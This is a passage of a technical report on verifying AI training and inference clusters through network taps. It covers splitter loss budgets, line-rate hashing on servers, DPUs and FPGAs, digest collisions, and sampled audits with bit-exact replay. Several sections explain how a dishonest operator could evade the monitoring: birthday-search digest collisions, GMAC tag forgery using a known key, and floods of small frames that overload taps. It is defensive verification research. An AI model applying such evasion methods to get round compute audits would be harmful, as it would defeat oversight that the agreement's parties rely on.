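| Avalanche photodiode, 53 GBaud | 8.8 to 11.8 dB | 1.8 to 4.8 dB | −1.2 to 1.8 dB |
| Ordinary photodiode, 112 GBaud | 1.5 to 4.5 dB | −5.5 to −2.5 dB | −8.5 to −5.5 dB |

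For today's 400G links, a 90/10 splitter with an avalanche photodiode is the safest combination. With a 95/5 splitter, the same receiver works only if the laser is fairly bright, but FS permits a DR4 laser to emit as little as −0.8 dBm.

These margins are also optimistic because they assume that the splitter sits close to the laser and that nothing else on the monitor path loses light. Siemon points out that the monitor path needs its own loss budget, and two connectors on it would add 0.7 dB of loss. In Cankaya's design, the optical switch that selects fibres at random for recording will also lose some light. On DR4 links, the switch would have to select all four fibres of a direction together, because the transmitter spreads the data across them.

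### Links at 1.6 terabits per second

Supplying both the live link and the tap with enough light is harder on the next generation of links. *802.3dj D3.0 Comment Resolution Optical Topics* (Issenhuth, Brown and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft specifications for 200 Gbps lanes, eight of which make a 1.6 Tbps link. The draft keeps the 3 dB allowance over 500 metres, minus up to 0.5 dB for reflections. The live link can therefore tolerate about the same splitters as before, but the tap's receiver needs much more light.

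No split ratio gives both the live link and the copy enough light. If launch powers stay at 0 to 3 dBm, a 50/50 splitter gives the 112 GBaud receiver reading the copy enough light but exceeds the live link's loss budget. A 70/30 splitter leaves the live link a margin of 0.25 dB with two connectors but exceeds the budget with four, and the copy is still too dim when the laser is weak. With a 90/10 splitter, the copy is at least 2.5 dB too dim for the receiver.

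Cankaya therefore thinks amplification is probably necessary at this speed. The amplifier would go on the monitor leg, where a fault could not interrupt training. Candidates include semiconductor amplifiers and bismuth-doped fibre, which amplifies light near 1,310 nanometres. But an amplifier boosts the noise along with the signal and adds some of its own, and Cankaya leaves open whether the result would be clean enough to read. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* leaves to future work the question of when passive taps for 800G and 1.6T links will be on sale.

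Standards writers are already working on 400 Gbps per lane. Welch, Parthasarthy and colleagues (*Building Toward a Baseline*, 2026) expect receivers to lose about another 3 dB of sensitivity, and propose making up half of it with brighter lasers. They also ask whether the present loss allowance is the right model for AI networks. If a standards committee reconsiders the allowance, it could reduce it, since many AI links are short, or keep enough of it for a splitter.

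### Optics packaged with the switch chip

In most switches, the laser and receiver sit in a module that a technician can unplug. *Co-packaged optics* save power by moving the receiver, and the modulator that encodes data in the laser's light, into the same package as the switch chip. Gazettabyte's *Ayar Labs prepares to fulfil its optical input-output (I/O) vision* reports that Broadcom has added co-packaged optics to its 102.4 Tbps switch chip and that NVIDIA has announced two families of switches with them. In both companies' designs, the lasers stay outside the package in separate plug-in modules.

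With co-packaged optics, fibre still leaves the switch, so a splitter can be fitted to it, but repairs are harder. If a tap leaves an ordinary link too dim, a technician can plug in a brighter module. In a co-packaged switch, the laser module is the only part a technician can easily replace, and a fault elsewhere in the optics may disable several ports at once. In a talk covered by Converge Digest, Meta's Drew Alduino asked whether the failure of one port could mean losing a whole switch.

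Such failures may be rare. Meta has logged about 15 million device-hours on co-packaged optics, which ran roughly five times as long between failures as comparable plug-in modules. In October 2025 Broadcom announced a million port-hours at Meta without a momentary loss of link, as Converge Digest reported. That is only about ten days of operation for the 4,096 links in the worked example. Neither company reported any test with a splitter in the path. Better reliability could make the small harm a tap does to a link tolerable, but only if the optics also have light to spare.

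### Google's bidirectional fibres

Some links that send light both ways along one fibre can still be tapped. Corning tested a 50/50 splitter on 100G multimode links of this kind, and at least 4.7 dB of margin remained. Those links use a different wavelength for each direction, so a filter can separate the two directions.

The links inside Google's TPU pods use the same wavelength in both directions. A circulator at each end steers outgoing light into the fibre and incoming light to the receiver, but it loses a good deal of the light. The fibres also pass through optical switches, which use mirrors or similar means to connect one fibre to another without converting the signal. Together, the circulators and switches account for most of the light loss the link can tolerate, leaving little room for a splitter. Any light the splitter reflected would also mix with the signal coming the other way,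 and no filter could separate them because they have the same wavelength.

Google could refit a pod with ordinary two-fibre optics, but doubling the number of fibres would also double the number of optical switches it needs, unless faster modules reduced the number of links. Cankaya suggests that these pods may need a new kind of tap.

### Copper

This kind of splitting doesn't work on a fast copper link, because a branch soldered onto the wire would reflect part of the signal back and corrupt the traffic. The signal is also too weak to divide. At 224 Gbps per lane, a copper channel can lose up to 45 dB, leaving about one part in 30,000 of the original power, and the receiver needs heavy digital processing to recover any bits. A tap has to do the same processing and then retransmit the signal, so it needs power, as Niagara Networks says all copper taps do. If the tap's electronics fail, the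 link can fail too.

Cankaya sees two ways to copy the traffic. One is to copy it inside the switch chip that joins the accelerators, such as NVIDIA's NVSwitch, where it already exists as clean digital data. Extra circuits would send a copy of a sample to a monitoring port. They would take up about as little of the chip as the circuits that makers build in for factory tests, and would not delay the traffic. But only the chip's maker can add them, and racks already in service would need new switch chips.

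The other way uses a *retimer*, a chip that receives a degraded signal, recovers the bits and transmits a fresh copy. Retimers for 224 Gbps lanes were due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. A retimer placed in the copper path could also send the recovered bits to a tap. Existing retimers have no output for those bits, so their makers would have to add one. The request would then go to those companies instead of NVIDIA, though someone would still have to fit the chips into NVIDIA's tightly packed racks.

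Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each. Cankaya expects more at 224 Gbps and calls the delay significant, but it may be tolerable for training. In the eight-GPU example from *The Life of a Token*, a ring all-reduce takes 14 rounds, so two retimers on the path between GPUs would add about 1.7 microseconds, compared with an interval of 1.5 milliseconds between exchanges. The delay would matter more for a larger group, or for a model answering users one token at a time. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

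## Can a device hash traffic at 400 Gbps and above?

Once the tap's receiver has turned the copied light back into bits, the tap has to compute digests at *line rate*, the full speed of the link. If it falls behind, it drops data and leaves gaps in the record. A 400 Gbps link carries up to 50 GB per second in each direction. The work also depends on the number of packets, because each one adds some fixed overhead regardless of its size.

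### Packets and digests per second

Ethernet wraps each packet in a frame, with an address header in front and a checksum behind. The smallest frame is 64 bytes long. The link also spends 20 bytes per frame on a start marker and a gap, so the smallest frame occupies 84 bytes, and a full link carries

400 × 10⁹ / (84 × 8) ≈ 595 million frames per second.

With frames of 9,000 bytes, close to the largest in common use, the rate falls to about 5.5 million. If the tap stores one digest per frame, the digests from one direction of a full link take up this much space each day:

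| Frame size | Frames per second | 16-byte digests | 32-byte digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 595 million | 823 TB | 1,646 TB |
| 1,500 bytes | 33 million | 45 TB | 91 TB |
| 4,096 bytes | 12 million | 17 TB | 34 TB |
| 9,000 bytes | 5.5 million | 7.7 TB | 15 TB |

A 400 Gbps link can carry about 4,320 TB a day. With the smallest frames and one 32-byte digest per frame, the log would need more than a third of that capacity.

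Gradient traffic is much easier to log. GPUs usually exchange gradients by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory and carries up to 4,096 bytes of data per packet. In the worked example, each link between pods sends about 5.9 GB per 25-second step, or an average of 57,000 full packets per second. Storing a 32-byte digest of each packet would take about 160 GB a day for each link. Covering many packets with one digest would shrink the log further.

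However, the prover chooses the packet size and could try to overload a tap by filling the link with 64-byte frames. A tap that cannot hash them all should at least count the frames it misses, so that the verifier can demand an explanation. Counting frames takes far less work than hashing them. The verifier could also cap the number of small frames on a scale-out link, though not at zero, because receivers acknowledge data with short packets.

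External links carry less data but in smaller packets. The 256-GPU pod that streams 385,000 tokens per second sends about as many packets, and Cankaya notes that a cheap 10 Gbps network card could monitor it with 90% of its capacity to spare. But if the operator merged the output of hundreds of pods to fill a 400 Gbps link, about 150 million 250-byte messages with ordinary headers would arrive per second. It would be easier to tap the traffic before the operator merges it.

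### Hashing on a server

Amodo Design, an engineering company, measured how well ordinary hardware handles these rates. Its test server had an AMD EPYC 9354P processor, whose 32 cores can each run two threads at once. The engineers compared BLAKE3, a general-purpose cryptographic hash like SHA-256, with several versions of AES-GMAC and SipHash, which take a secret key as well as the data and produce short outputs called tags.

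The engineers first hashed data already in the server's memory, without a network. With all 64 threads running, AES-GMAC and the 128-bit form of SipHash-1-3, a fast version of SipHash, exceeded 400 Gbps at every input size from 64 bytes up. BLAKE3 did so only with inputs above roughly 4 KB. It is fast because it processes many parts of a long input in parallel, and a single packet is too short to benefit from this.

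Next, a second machine sent live packets to the server over a 400 Gbps link. The server received them using DPDK, software that delivers packets directly to a program instead of passing them through the operating system. It hashed only the payloads.

| Frame size | Functions that kept up | Threads they needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 128 bytes | None | – |
| 512 bytes | None | – |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash, AES-GMAC | SipHash 48, AES-GMAC 63 |
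| 4,096 bytes | AES-GMAC, SipHash | AES-GMAC 16, SipHash 32 |
| 9,000 bytes | All, including BLAKE3 | Different for each function |

With 64-byte frames, the server fell behind even though the sending machine could not fill the link. The server spent most of its time receiving each packet and starting a new hash. Performance worsened with more than 32 threads because pairs of threads then had to share a core, and their queues overflowed. Amodo thinks a server with 64 physical cores might keep up with 512-byte frames.

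These results suggest that a server can log gradient traffic at 400 Gbps, but the test traffic may have been easier to handle than a real cluster's. The engineers varied the source addresses so that the network card would spread the packets evenly over the cores. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends a long stream to a single neighbour. If the card treated that stream as one flow, it would send every packet to the same core. Amodo says it still has to find out how closely its test resembles real cluster traffic.

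Space is another obstacle. Amodo expects this approach to need a two-rack-unit server for every link. The pod in the worked example has 256 links to other pods, so it would need 256 hashing servers for its outgoing traffic alone. If the pod were made up of eight-GPU machines, that would be eight hashing servers per machine.

### Hashing on a network card

A *data processing unit* (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and accelerators, and takes up much less room than a server. Amodo tested NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which supports 400 Gbps networking. None of the functions reached 400 Gbps on its 16 Arm cores. The card also has a dedicated AES encryption engine that can compute AES-GMAC tags, but the engine's speed levelled off at about 162 Gbps whatever the packet size.

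The bottleneck is the card's memory. The engine reads a frame from memory, computes the tag, and writes back both the tag and a copy of the frame. A tap doesn't need the copy, but NVIDIA's software interface always returns it. Each byte therefore crosses the memory connection twice, so at 162 Gbps the memory has to move about 324 Gbps. The benchmark used data that was already in memory. In a working tap, each byte would cross a third time because the card would first have to write arriving frames to memory, so the real limit is probably lower.

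NVIDIA advertises 400 Gbps for AES-GCM, the encryption method that includes GMAC, in a mode that checks packets as they arrive, without first storing them in memory. In this mode, software learns only whether a packet's tag was correct and cannot read the tag itself. The tag also covers a sequence number, so identical data sent twice would produce two different tags. BlueField-3 has no SHA engine, and the older BlueField-2, which has one, supports only 200 Gbps.

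### Digest length

An *n*-bit digest has *N* = 2ⁿ possible values. Since every new digest could match any earlier one, the first accidental collision comes much sooner than *N* might suggest. Amodo uses the standard birthday approximation, by which the expected number of digests before a collision is

√(π*N*/2).

With 64-bit digests, the first collision between two different frames is expected after about 5.4 billion frames. A link carrying 595 million frames per second would reach that number in nine seconds, and one carrying 5.5 million would reach it in 16 minutes. With 128-bit digests, the expected number rises to 2.3 × 10¹⁹, which would take about 1,200 years at the higher rate and 130,000 years at the lower one. Amodo therefore sets 128 bits as the minimum.

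That is long enough to prevent accidental collisions, but an attacker can search for one deliberately. If the prover wants to send out the results of a secret job, it can take a file of those results and an innocent file of the same length, and generate many versions of each by changing a few unimportant bytes at the end. Once a version of one file has the same digest as a version of the other, the prover sends the secret version across the link and later gives the auditor the innocent one. With a 128-bit digest, finding such a pair takes about 2⁶⁴ hashes by the birthday approximation, far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ needed to match a digest the tap has already recorded.

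The prover also has a lot of computing power. If each of 16,384 accelerators could compute a billion hashes per second, which is an assumed rate, together they would compute 2⁶⁴ hashes in about 13 days. The prover could do this search in advance and in private.

A collision is more useful to the prover when the digest covers more data. Disguising one packet every two weeks would not hide a training run that sends billions of packets per step, but if one digest covers a whole file, one collision could disguise a model's complete weights. The innocent data that the prover presents instead must also pass the audit. If the verifier reruns the declared computation, the prover has little freedom to vary that data, but a log file or an uploaded image may contain many bytes that nobody can check.

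A 256-bit digest removes the problem because finding a collision would take about 2¹²⁸ hashes, the figure *LIHA* (Dehghanchaleshtori, Dalia and colleagues, 2026) gives for SHA-256. The same 16,384 accelerators would need more than 10¹⁷ years to compute that many. However, the digests would need twice as much storage.

### The trouble with secret keys

AES-GMAC and SipHash, the functions that did best in Amodo's tests, are *message authentication codes*, which let two parties who share a secret key detect whether an outsider has tampered with a message. Amodo sees the key as a possible advantage because only the verifier's device could have produced a valid tag. A digital signature on an ordinary digest would offer the same assurance.

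In an audit, however, the prover is the party most likely to tamper, and it has reason to demand the key. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover recomputes every digest to check that the tap is not sending the verifier secrets disguised as hashes. If the hash function is keyed, the prover needs the key to do this.

Anyone who has the key can easily make GMAC collisions. GMAC divides a message into 16-byte blocks *m*₁ to *mₙ* and treats each as a number in a special arithmetic, in which addition is the bitwise exclusive-or. The tag is

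*m*₁*H*ⁿ⁺¹ + *m*₂*H*ⁿ + … + *mₙH*² + *LH* + *s*,

where *H* comes from the key, *L* encodes the message's length, and *s* is a mask computed from the key and a *nonce*, a number meant for a single use. Suppose the prover adds some value *d* to the first block and *dH* to the second. The first change adds *dH*ⁿ⁺¹ to the tag, and so does the second. In this arithmetic, any number added to itself gives zero, so the tag stays the same.

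By the same reasoning, the prover could replace a whole packet of gradients and restore the old tag by adjusting 16 bytes, which takes a few multiplications instead of 2⁶⁴ hashes. Amodo rejects simple checksums because of this weakness. In its example, someone changes a transfer of 1000 to 9000, then adjusts six characters of padding to keep the CRC32 checksum the same.

SipHash has no such simple formula, but it relies on a secret key and was not designed to resist collisions by someone who knows that key. Its longest standard output is 128 bits, so finding a collision would take at most about 2⁶⁴ hashes even if the function had no weaknesses.

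The key could be revealed after the traffic has passed, but the prover would first have to commit to its own log with a strong hash. Otherwise, it could use the key to construct a false preimage before the audit. After committing, the prover could use the key to recompute the tags. This might work, but the prover would have to hash all the traffic itself and would discover any leak only afterwards. The tap would also need a fresh nonce for every tag. If it reused a nonce so that identical data gave identical tags, the masks would cancel out between any two tags, and a prover who knew the data could solve for *H* without receiving the key.

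An ordinary hash with a 256-bit digest avoids these difficulties. BLAKE3 is the only one Amodo tested, and it kept up with live packets only when they were 9,000 bytes, more than twice the usual RDMA limit. The published results do not include SHA-256 or SHA-3. Amodo has therefore shown hashing at 400 Gbps on gradient-sized packets only with functions that a verifier probably should not use.

### Hashing on an FPGA

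A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture. It can run many copies of a hash circuit in parallel on data arriving directly from the link. Cankaya estimates that a circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function that suits hardware well, can process 34 Gbps on an older Virtex-7 FPGA. Twelve such circuits would handle about 410 Gbps.

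Each circuit, or core, uses about 5,500 look-up tables, the small configurable units that make up most of an FPGA's logic. Twelve cores would occupy about 13% of the Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P, a mid-range chip. Cankaya adds 5% to 10% for reading packet headers and concludes that the whole job would take less than a quarter of the chip.

The speed per core is plausible. *A Novel Hardware Architecture for Enhancing the Keccak Hash Function* (2023) reports 38 Gbps on a Virtex-7 for a design that works on several stages of the calculation at once. The KU15P is a newer chip and might run the same circuit faster. But twelve cores are enough only if the packets are long.

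SHA-3 works in fixed blocks. With a 256-bit digest, it takes in 1,088 bits, or 136 bytes, each time it scrambles its internal state, as *CryptoSRAM* (2025) explains. A 64-byte frame uses up a whole block, although it fills less than half of it. Because SHA-3 always adds at least a few bits of padding, a 136-byte frame needs two blocks. At 34 Gbps, a core gets through 31.25 million blocks per second, which gives these requirements for a full 400 Gbps link:

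| Frame size | Blocks per frame | Blocks per second | Cores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 1 | 595 million | 20 |
| 136 bytes | 2 | 641 million | 21 |
| 1,500 bytes | 12 | 395 million | 13 |
| 9,000 bytes | 67 | 371 million | 12 |

Short packets would therefore overwhelm the twelve-core design, but twenty-one cores could handle them. These would occupy about 22% of the KU15P, or roughly 30% with header reading included. An FPGA of this size has enough logic to hash a 400 Gbps link even under the worst load a prover could send, which Amodo's server could not do.

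Getting the signal into this chip is harder. A 400G-DR4 link uses four lanes of 106.25 Gbps with four-level signalling (PAM4). According to Xilinx's *UltraScale+ FPGA Product Selection Guide*, the KU15P has 32 fast transceivers, which run at up to 32.75 Gbps, and 44 slower ones. None can receive PAM4. AMD's *High Speed Serial* lists 400G Ethernet for the faster type only as 16 lanes with two-level signalling, so another chip would have to convert the four lanes into 16 slower ones.

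Each of the 16 lanes would run at about 26.6 Gbps, including coding overhead. For the same type of transceiver in the related Virtex family, AMD's *GTY Transceiver Switching Characteristics* lists a limit of 25.785 Gbps in the slowest grade of chip, so a designer would probably need a faster grade. With a converter for each direction, the 32 transceivers would be just enough to receive both directions of one link.

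The tap also has to correct errors, because PAM4 links routinely misread some bits and rely on an error-correcting code to repair them. Without this step, the tap's digests would be useless. The KU15P's built-in Ethernet circuits run at 100 Gbps each, as AMD's *Integrated Interface Block for 100G Ethernet MAC and PCS* (2024) specifies, so engineers would have to build the 400 Gbps version, including error correction, from the chip's remaining logic. Cankaya's estimate does not include this extra logic.

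Other FPGAs are better suited. Two larger Virtex chips of the same generation, the VU27P and VU29P, have 48 PAM4 transceivers each and built-in circuits for the error-correcting code. AMD's newer Versal chips include transceivers of up to 112 Gbps, fast enough to read a DR4 lane directly. iWave (2026) sells a complete board for 400G Ethernet, built around an Altera Agilex 7 FPGA, and Achronix's *400 GbE SmartNIC IP Sets Up FPGA-Based Traffic Management* describes a 400 Gbps packet interface for its Speedster7t. Using one of these chips would change Cankaya's cost estimate more than the feasibility of the design.

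Engineers have separately built most of the parts for an FPGA tap that hashes every payload at 400 Gbps, but the complete device exists only as a calculation. Cankaya cites commercial FPGA cards that capture two 200 Gbps streams without loss, and a 2018 design that reads packet headers at more than 1 Tbps. To test the logic of their gateway for external links, Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, which they did not expect to be fast. The simulation ran at about 39 Mbps, some 10,000 times too slow for a 400 Gbps link. Amodo plans to build an FPGA prototype.

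In the closest recent result, from October 2026, Dehghanchaleshtori and colleagues built an FPGA system that computes a SHA-256 digest for every packet at 100 Gbps, so that a network can reject packets with forged source addresses. A tap would need to run four times as fast. It would also have to hash up to 4,096 bytes of payload in each packet, while this system hashes only a few header fields and a 64-byte key. The system does show that a circuit can start a new hash for every packet on a fast link, which Amodo's server struggled to do.

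### Buffers and samples

A tap may not need to hash as fast as the data arrives. In the worked example, each link between pods is busy for only about 0.12 seconds of every step. A tap with enough fast memory could store the 5.9 GB burst and hash it over the whole step at about 2 Gbps. A single SHA-3 core could run many times faster than that. Xilinx lists FPGAs with 8 or 16 GB of memory in the same package. However, a prover could overflow the buffer by keeping the link busy, so the tap would have to record any overflow.

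Cankaya proposes random sampling between pods, which has a similar effect. At a rate of 0.01%, it leaves only about 20 Gbps per pod to hash. The tap still has to read the selected link at full speed, but it can hold a short sample in memory and hash it afterwards.

The storage network would need more hashing power, because Cankaya wants to cover all of its traffic. Since storage links are rarely busy at the same time, a shared group of FPGAs could serve a whole pod. Cankaya plans for 3 Tbps and suggests three to six mid-range chips. Each KU15P can take in about 800 Gbps through its fast transceivers, so at least four would be needed. The prover could not run all its storage links at full speed at once, which Cankaya considers a minor restriction that the taps could check.

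### 800 Gbps and 1.6 Tbps

The hashing capacity a device needs grows in proportion to link speed. At the worst-case packet size, SHA-3 would need 42 cores at 800 Gbps and 83 at 1.6 Tbps. The 83 cores would fill 87% of a KU15P but only about a quarter of a VU29P, so a large FPGA has enough logic for either speed.

A server would reach its limits at lower speeds. The PCIe slot that connects a network card to the processor carries about 512 Gbps in version 5.0 and 1,024 Gbps in version 6.0. An 800 Gbps tap would therefore need PCIe 6.0, and a 1.6 Tbps tap would need more than one PCIe 6.0 slot and far more cores. The BlueField-4 DPU supports 800 Gbps networking. Amodo thinks a card with 32 to 64 cores might have enough processing power for 400 Gbps, but did not test one.

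FPGAs can already receive the signal at 800 Gbps. AMD markets its 112 Gbps transceivers for 800 Gbps networks, whose links can use eight lanes of the same speed as DR4's. iWave describes its Agilex board as capable of "800G-class throughput", but this refers to moving data, and iWave does not claim that the board can hash it. Cankaya writes that FPGA taps can read headers and timestamp packets at 800 Gbps and above, but cites monitoring products that only reach 400 Gbps.

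Traffic on the 1.6 Tbps links that operators began installing in 2026 is harder to hash because each lane carries about 200 Gbps, nearly twice what AMD's fastest listed transceiver can read. A tap could use a converter to split every lane in two, or commercial network hardware could receive the signal and share the packets among several slower hashing devices. Cankaya suggests a version of the second approach for storage traffic, in which network cards such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 pass data to a bank of FPGAs or purpose-built hashing chips. Amodo considers hashing at 1.6 Tbps difficult for now because so little suitable hardware is available.

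## How does an auditor get from digests to a check on training?

A digest becomes evidence about training only when the prover produces its preimage and a replay of the declared computation yields the same data. Cankaya gives the most detailed procedure for this, using a request to a chatbot as the example:

1. The prover declares which models, data and code the cluster runs.
2. The tap copies everything on the link, including file transfers and administrators' sessions, without trying to tell one kind of traffic from another.
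3. The tap hashes the payloads in groups of packets and sends the digests to both parties, who store them and note when each one arrived. It adds no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
4. Later, the verifier picks digests at random and challenges the prover to account for them.
5. The prover sends the preimages into a closed facility, which Cankaya would put inside the prover's own data centre, along with the details that a replay requires.
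6. Computers in the facility hash the preimages to confirm that this is the data that crossed the link, then run the declared computation again.
7. They compare the new output with the preimage and check whether the computation complied with the agreement.
8. The facility releases a verdict in an agreed form. If nothing is wrong, this may be just the list of digests it examined.

The prover must not know in advance which digests the verifier will pick, or it could behave honestly only where the verifier will look. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) therefore has the verifier choose a random seed before training starts and publish only a commitment to it. The verifier reveals the seed once the prover's record is closed, and the seed determines which parts to check.

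An audit can fail in three ways. If the prover cannot produce a preimage that matches the digest, it fails the challenge outright. If the preimage matches but the replay gives a different output, the declaration may be false or some equipment may be faulty, so both sides have to investigate. Each party also has its own computer in the facility, and if these computers give different results, no verdict leaves the facility until the parties find out why.

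The facility can use a fast machine for the replay even if nobody trusts that machine. Cankaya suggests giving it only the inputs, not the output the prover claims. A compromised machine then cannot fake a match, because it doesn't have the output it would need to copy.

### The hashing boundary and the manifest

The *hashing boundary* is the rule for how many packets go into one digest. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, the boundary is 150 Ethernet frames, and each frame carries one token. The first prompt produces a 120-token answer, and the second produces a 70-token answer. The first digest covers all of the first answer and tokens 1 to 30 of the second. The second digest covers tokens 31 to 70 of the second answer and the 110 frames that follow.

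The prover keeps a table that lists the prompts and the parts of answers behind each digest. If the verifier challenges the first digest, the prover looks it up and sends both prompts and their answers to the facility. The facility runs the model on the prompts, rebuilds the 150 frames in the right order and hashes them.

Real traffic would mix frames from many users' answers. The 256-GPU pod described earlier sends about 385,000 tokens per second, so 150 frames pass in 0.4 milliseconds, while each user waits around 30 milliseconds for the next token. One digest would therefore cover single tokens from about 150 different answers, and the facility would have to rerun part of each. Hashing each connection's frames separately would avoid this, but the tap would then have to track connections, which the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues already does for other reasons.

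A short boundary reduces the computation needed for each check but produces more digests. With one digest per frame, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could generate up to 200 petabytes (PB) of digests a year. A boundary of 150 frames would cut that to about 1.3 PB. A single digest could even cover a month of traffic, but checking it would take a month's worth of recomputation.

The boundary also protects the prover's secrets. A model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each digest covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash every possible frame beforehand and look up the token behind each digest. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier running one specialized chip for a month could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or setting the boundary at 100 frames, which makes guessing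 hopeless.

Cankaya calls the prover's account of the data behind the digests a *manifest*. The full version stays private, but the prover may also give the verifier a public one with coarse labels, such as "answer to a prompt" or "file download". Without labels, the verifier could only challenge long runs of digests and hope they contained complete files. The prover gains little by mislabelling, since the facility compares the labels with the preimages.

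### Why gradients are harder to check

A prover can feasibly store what a chatbot sends. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would send at most 1,260 PB of answers a year, or about 3.5 PB a day, even with every token in its own wrapper. In the earlier worked example of training, 4,096 accelerators in 16 pods send 83 PB of gradients a day, almost 600 times as much per accelerator. Cankaya and colleagues consider it infeasible to store all of a cluster's internal traffic. The prover would therefore have to regenerate the gradients when challenged, and the new bytes would have to be identical to the originals to match a digest.

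Repeating the arithmetic may not reproduce the same packets, because an operating system can divide the same stream into TCP packets differently each time. Cankaya reports that research awaiting publication has used a custom networking program to produce identical frames across several machines. But GPUs usually exchange gradients by RDMA, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that RDMA packets contain sequence numbers and checksums that the tap would have to strip out before hashing.

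Retransmissions can also cause mismatches. If the network loses a packet after it has passed the tap, the sender transmits it again, so the tap records it twice. If each digest covers a fixed number of packets, the extra one shifts every later boundary, and none of the digests after it will match. The tap could discard repeats by checking sequence numbers, but this would make its logic more complicated.

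The communication library that performs the all-reduce adds further variation. In NVIDIA's library, NCCL, the order of the bytes on the wire depends on buffer sizes, thread counts and the choice of algorithm. The gradients of one weight matrix may also span many links, since each accelerator in the worked example sends a 256th of its pod's gradients over its own link. To interpret a recording, the auditor needs a map from positions in the stream to positions in the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this mapping as one of the most important unsolved problems in their proposal. They suggest a modified NCCL with a documented format, a software layer that gives the tap a standardized copy, or an official NVIDIA mode for verification.

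Even with a perfect map, most chunks recorded from a ring all-reduce are partial sums, not any one machine's gradients. Suppose A sends to B, B to C, and C to D. A tap between C and D records (A + B) + C, so the auditor has to recompute all three contributions and add them in that order.

The order matters because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but even a difference in the last bit changes a digest completely.

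In a ring of 16 pods, the chunks contain from 1 to 15 contributions during the first 15 rounds and all 16 during the last 15. To check one chunk, the auditor must therefore redo the work of 12 pods, on average, for one training step. In the worked example, that takes about 21 accelerator-hours.

### Recording random samples

Cankaya proposes randomly sampling the links between pods. The monitor legs lead to an optical switch with 256 inputs and one output, which connects one link at a time to the recording equipment. The prover cannot predict which link will be connected.

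The tap could store the sampled tensors instead of just their digests. The auditor could then compare the numbers directly and accept small rounding differences, which isn't possible with digests. But the tap would then hold the prover's secrets in readable form.

The prover would attach a short label to every transfer, giving the job, the kind of tensor, the layer and the training step. Otherwise, the auditor would have to search for the captured fragment among the enormous tensors produced during replay. The prover could give a false label, but this would lead to a mismatch, because a gradient fragment contains so many numbers that it is effectively unique.

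Selecting one link out of 256 captures 0.39% of the traffic, well above the 0.01%, or 20 Gbps per pod, that Cankaya gives as a possible sampling rate. To reach 0.01%, the tap must also record only about a fortieth of the time, for example 26 milliseconds in every second. DR4 links have eight fibres each, so selecting one link would take eight of the switches moving together.

The 20 Gbps figure assumes that the links are always full. In the worked example, they are busy for only 0.12 seconds of every 25-second step, so most recording windows would capture nothing. If the tap recorded one window at a random moment each second, it would catch part of a burst about once every three minutes, or 500 times a day in each pod. The captured data would total about 1 TB a day, which is easy to store.

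### How many samples are enough?

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records come from undeclared work, and the auditor examines *n* records at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *p* of being innocent, so the probability that all of them are innocent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To have a 99% chance of detection when *p* is 1%, the auditor needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.01. This gives *n* ≥ ln(0.01)/ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2, or 459 records. The same calculation for other shares gives:

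| Undeclared share of records | Samples for 95% detection | Samples for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so auditing a huge cluster takes no more samples than auditing a small one. However, *p* is a share of the records, which may differ greatly from the share of computing. For example, a secret job that runs inside one rack could use 1% of a cluster's accelerators and send almost nothing between pods.

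The formula also assumes the samples are independent. Hundreds of fragments from one afternoon are likely to come from the same job, so the auditor has to spread the samples over the whole period. If examining an illicit record exposes it only half the time, the auditor needs 919 samples instead of 459.

False alarms are also a problem. If honest records fail the check one time in a thousand, an audit of 459 honest records has a 37% chance of at least one failure. A replay that is only close to the original may therefore not be good enough.

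For gradients, 459 checks at 21 accelerator-hours each take about 9,800 accelerator-hours, less than 0.2% of a two-month run on the example's 4,096 accelerators. But the auditor must have the model's weights from each sampled step. If the prover saved them only every 100 steps, the auditor would have to replay about 50 extra steps for each sample, and the audit would use about 11% as much accelerator time as the run.

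Saving the weights at every step would avoid this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the weights from the last 100 steps, which would take about 81 TB for a model with 405 billion weights. With 25-second steps, this covers only the last 42 minutes, so the verifier would have to issue its challenges almost immediately. Keeping the weights from every step for two months would take about 166 PB in the worked example, no more than it would take to store two days of the gradient traffic.

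### How exact can replay be?

Much of the slight variation in GPU results between runs has identifiable causes. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests of models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size, which is the number of inputs the GPU processes together, shifted the results by up to about one part in 10,000 in 16-bit arithmetic. The batch size affects how the GPU divides up its sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers.

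If the prover records such details, the auditor can reproduce the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that two popular inference programs gave repeatable results without special settings that slow them down, provided they avoided operations whose order varies with timing. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduced the outputs of several NVIDIA GPU models bit for bit in software, so an auditor would not need identical hardware.

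The record would have to include the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The emulator is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not optimized its speed.

Another approach is to make the result independent of batch size, which an auditor would then not need to reconstruct. Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that does this for one of its large commercial models, reportedly with little loss of speed.

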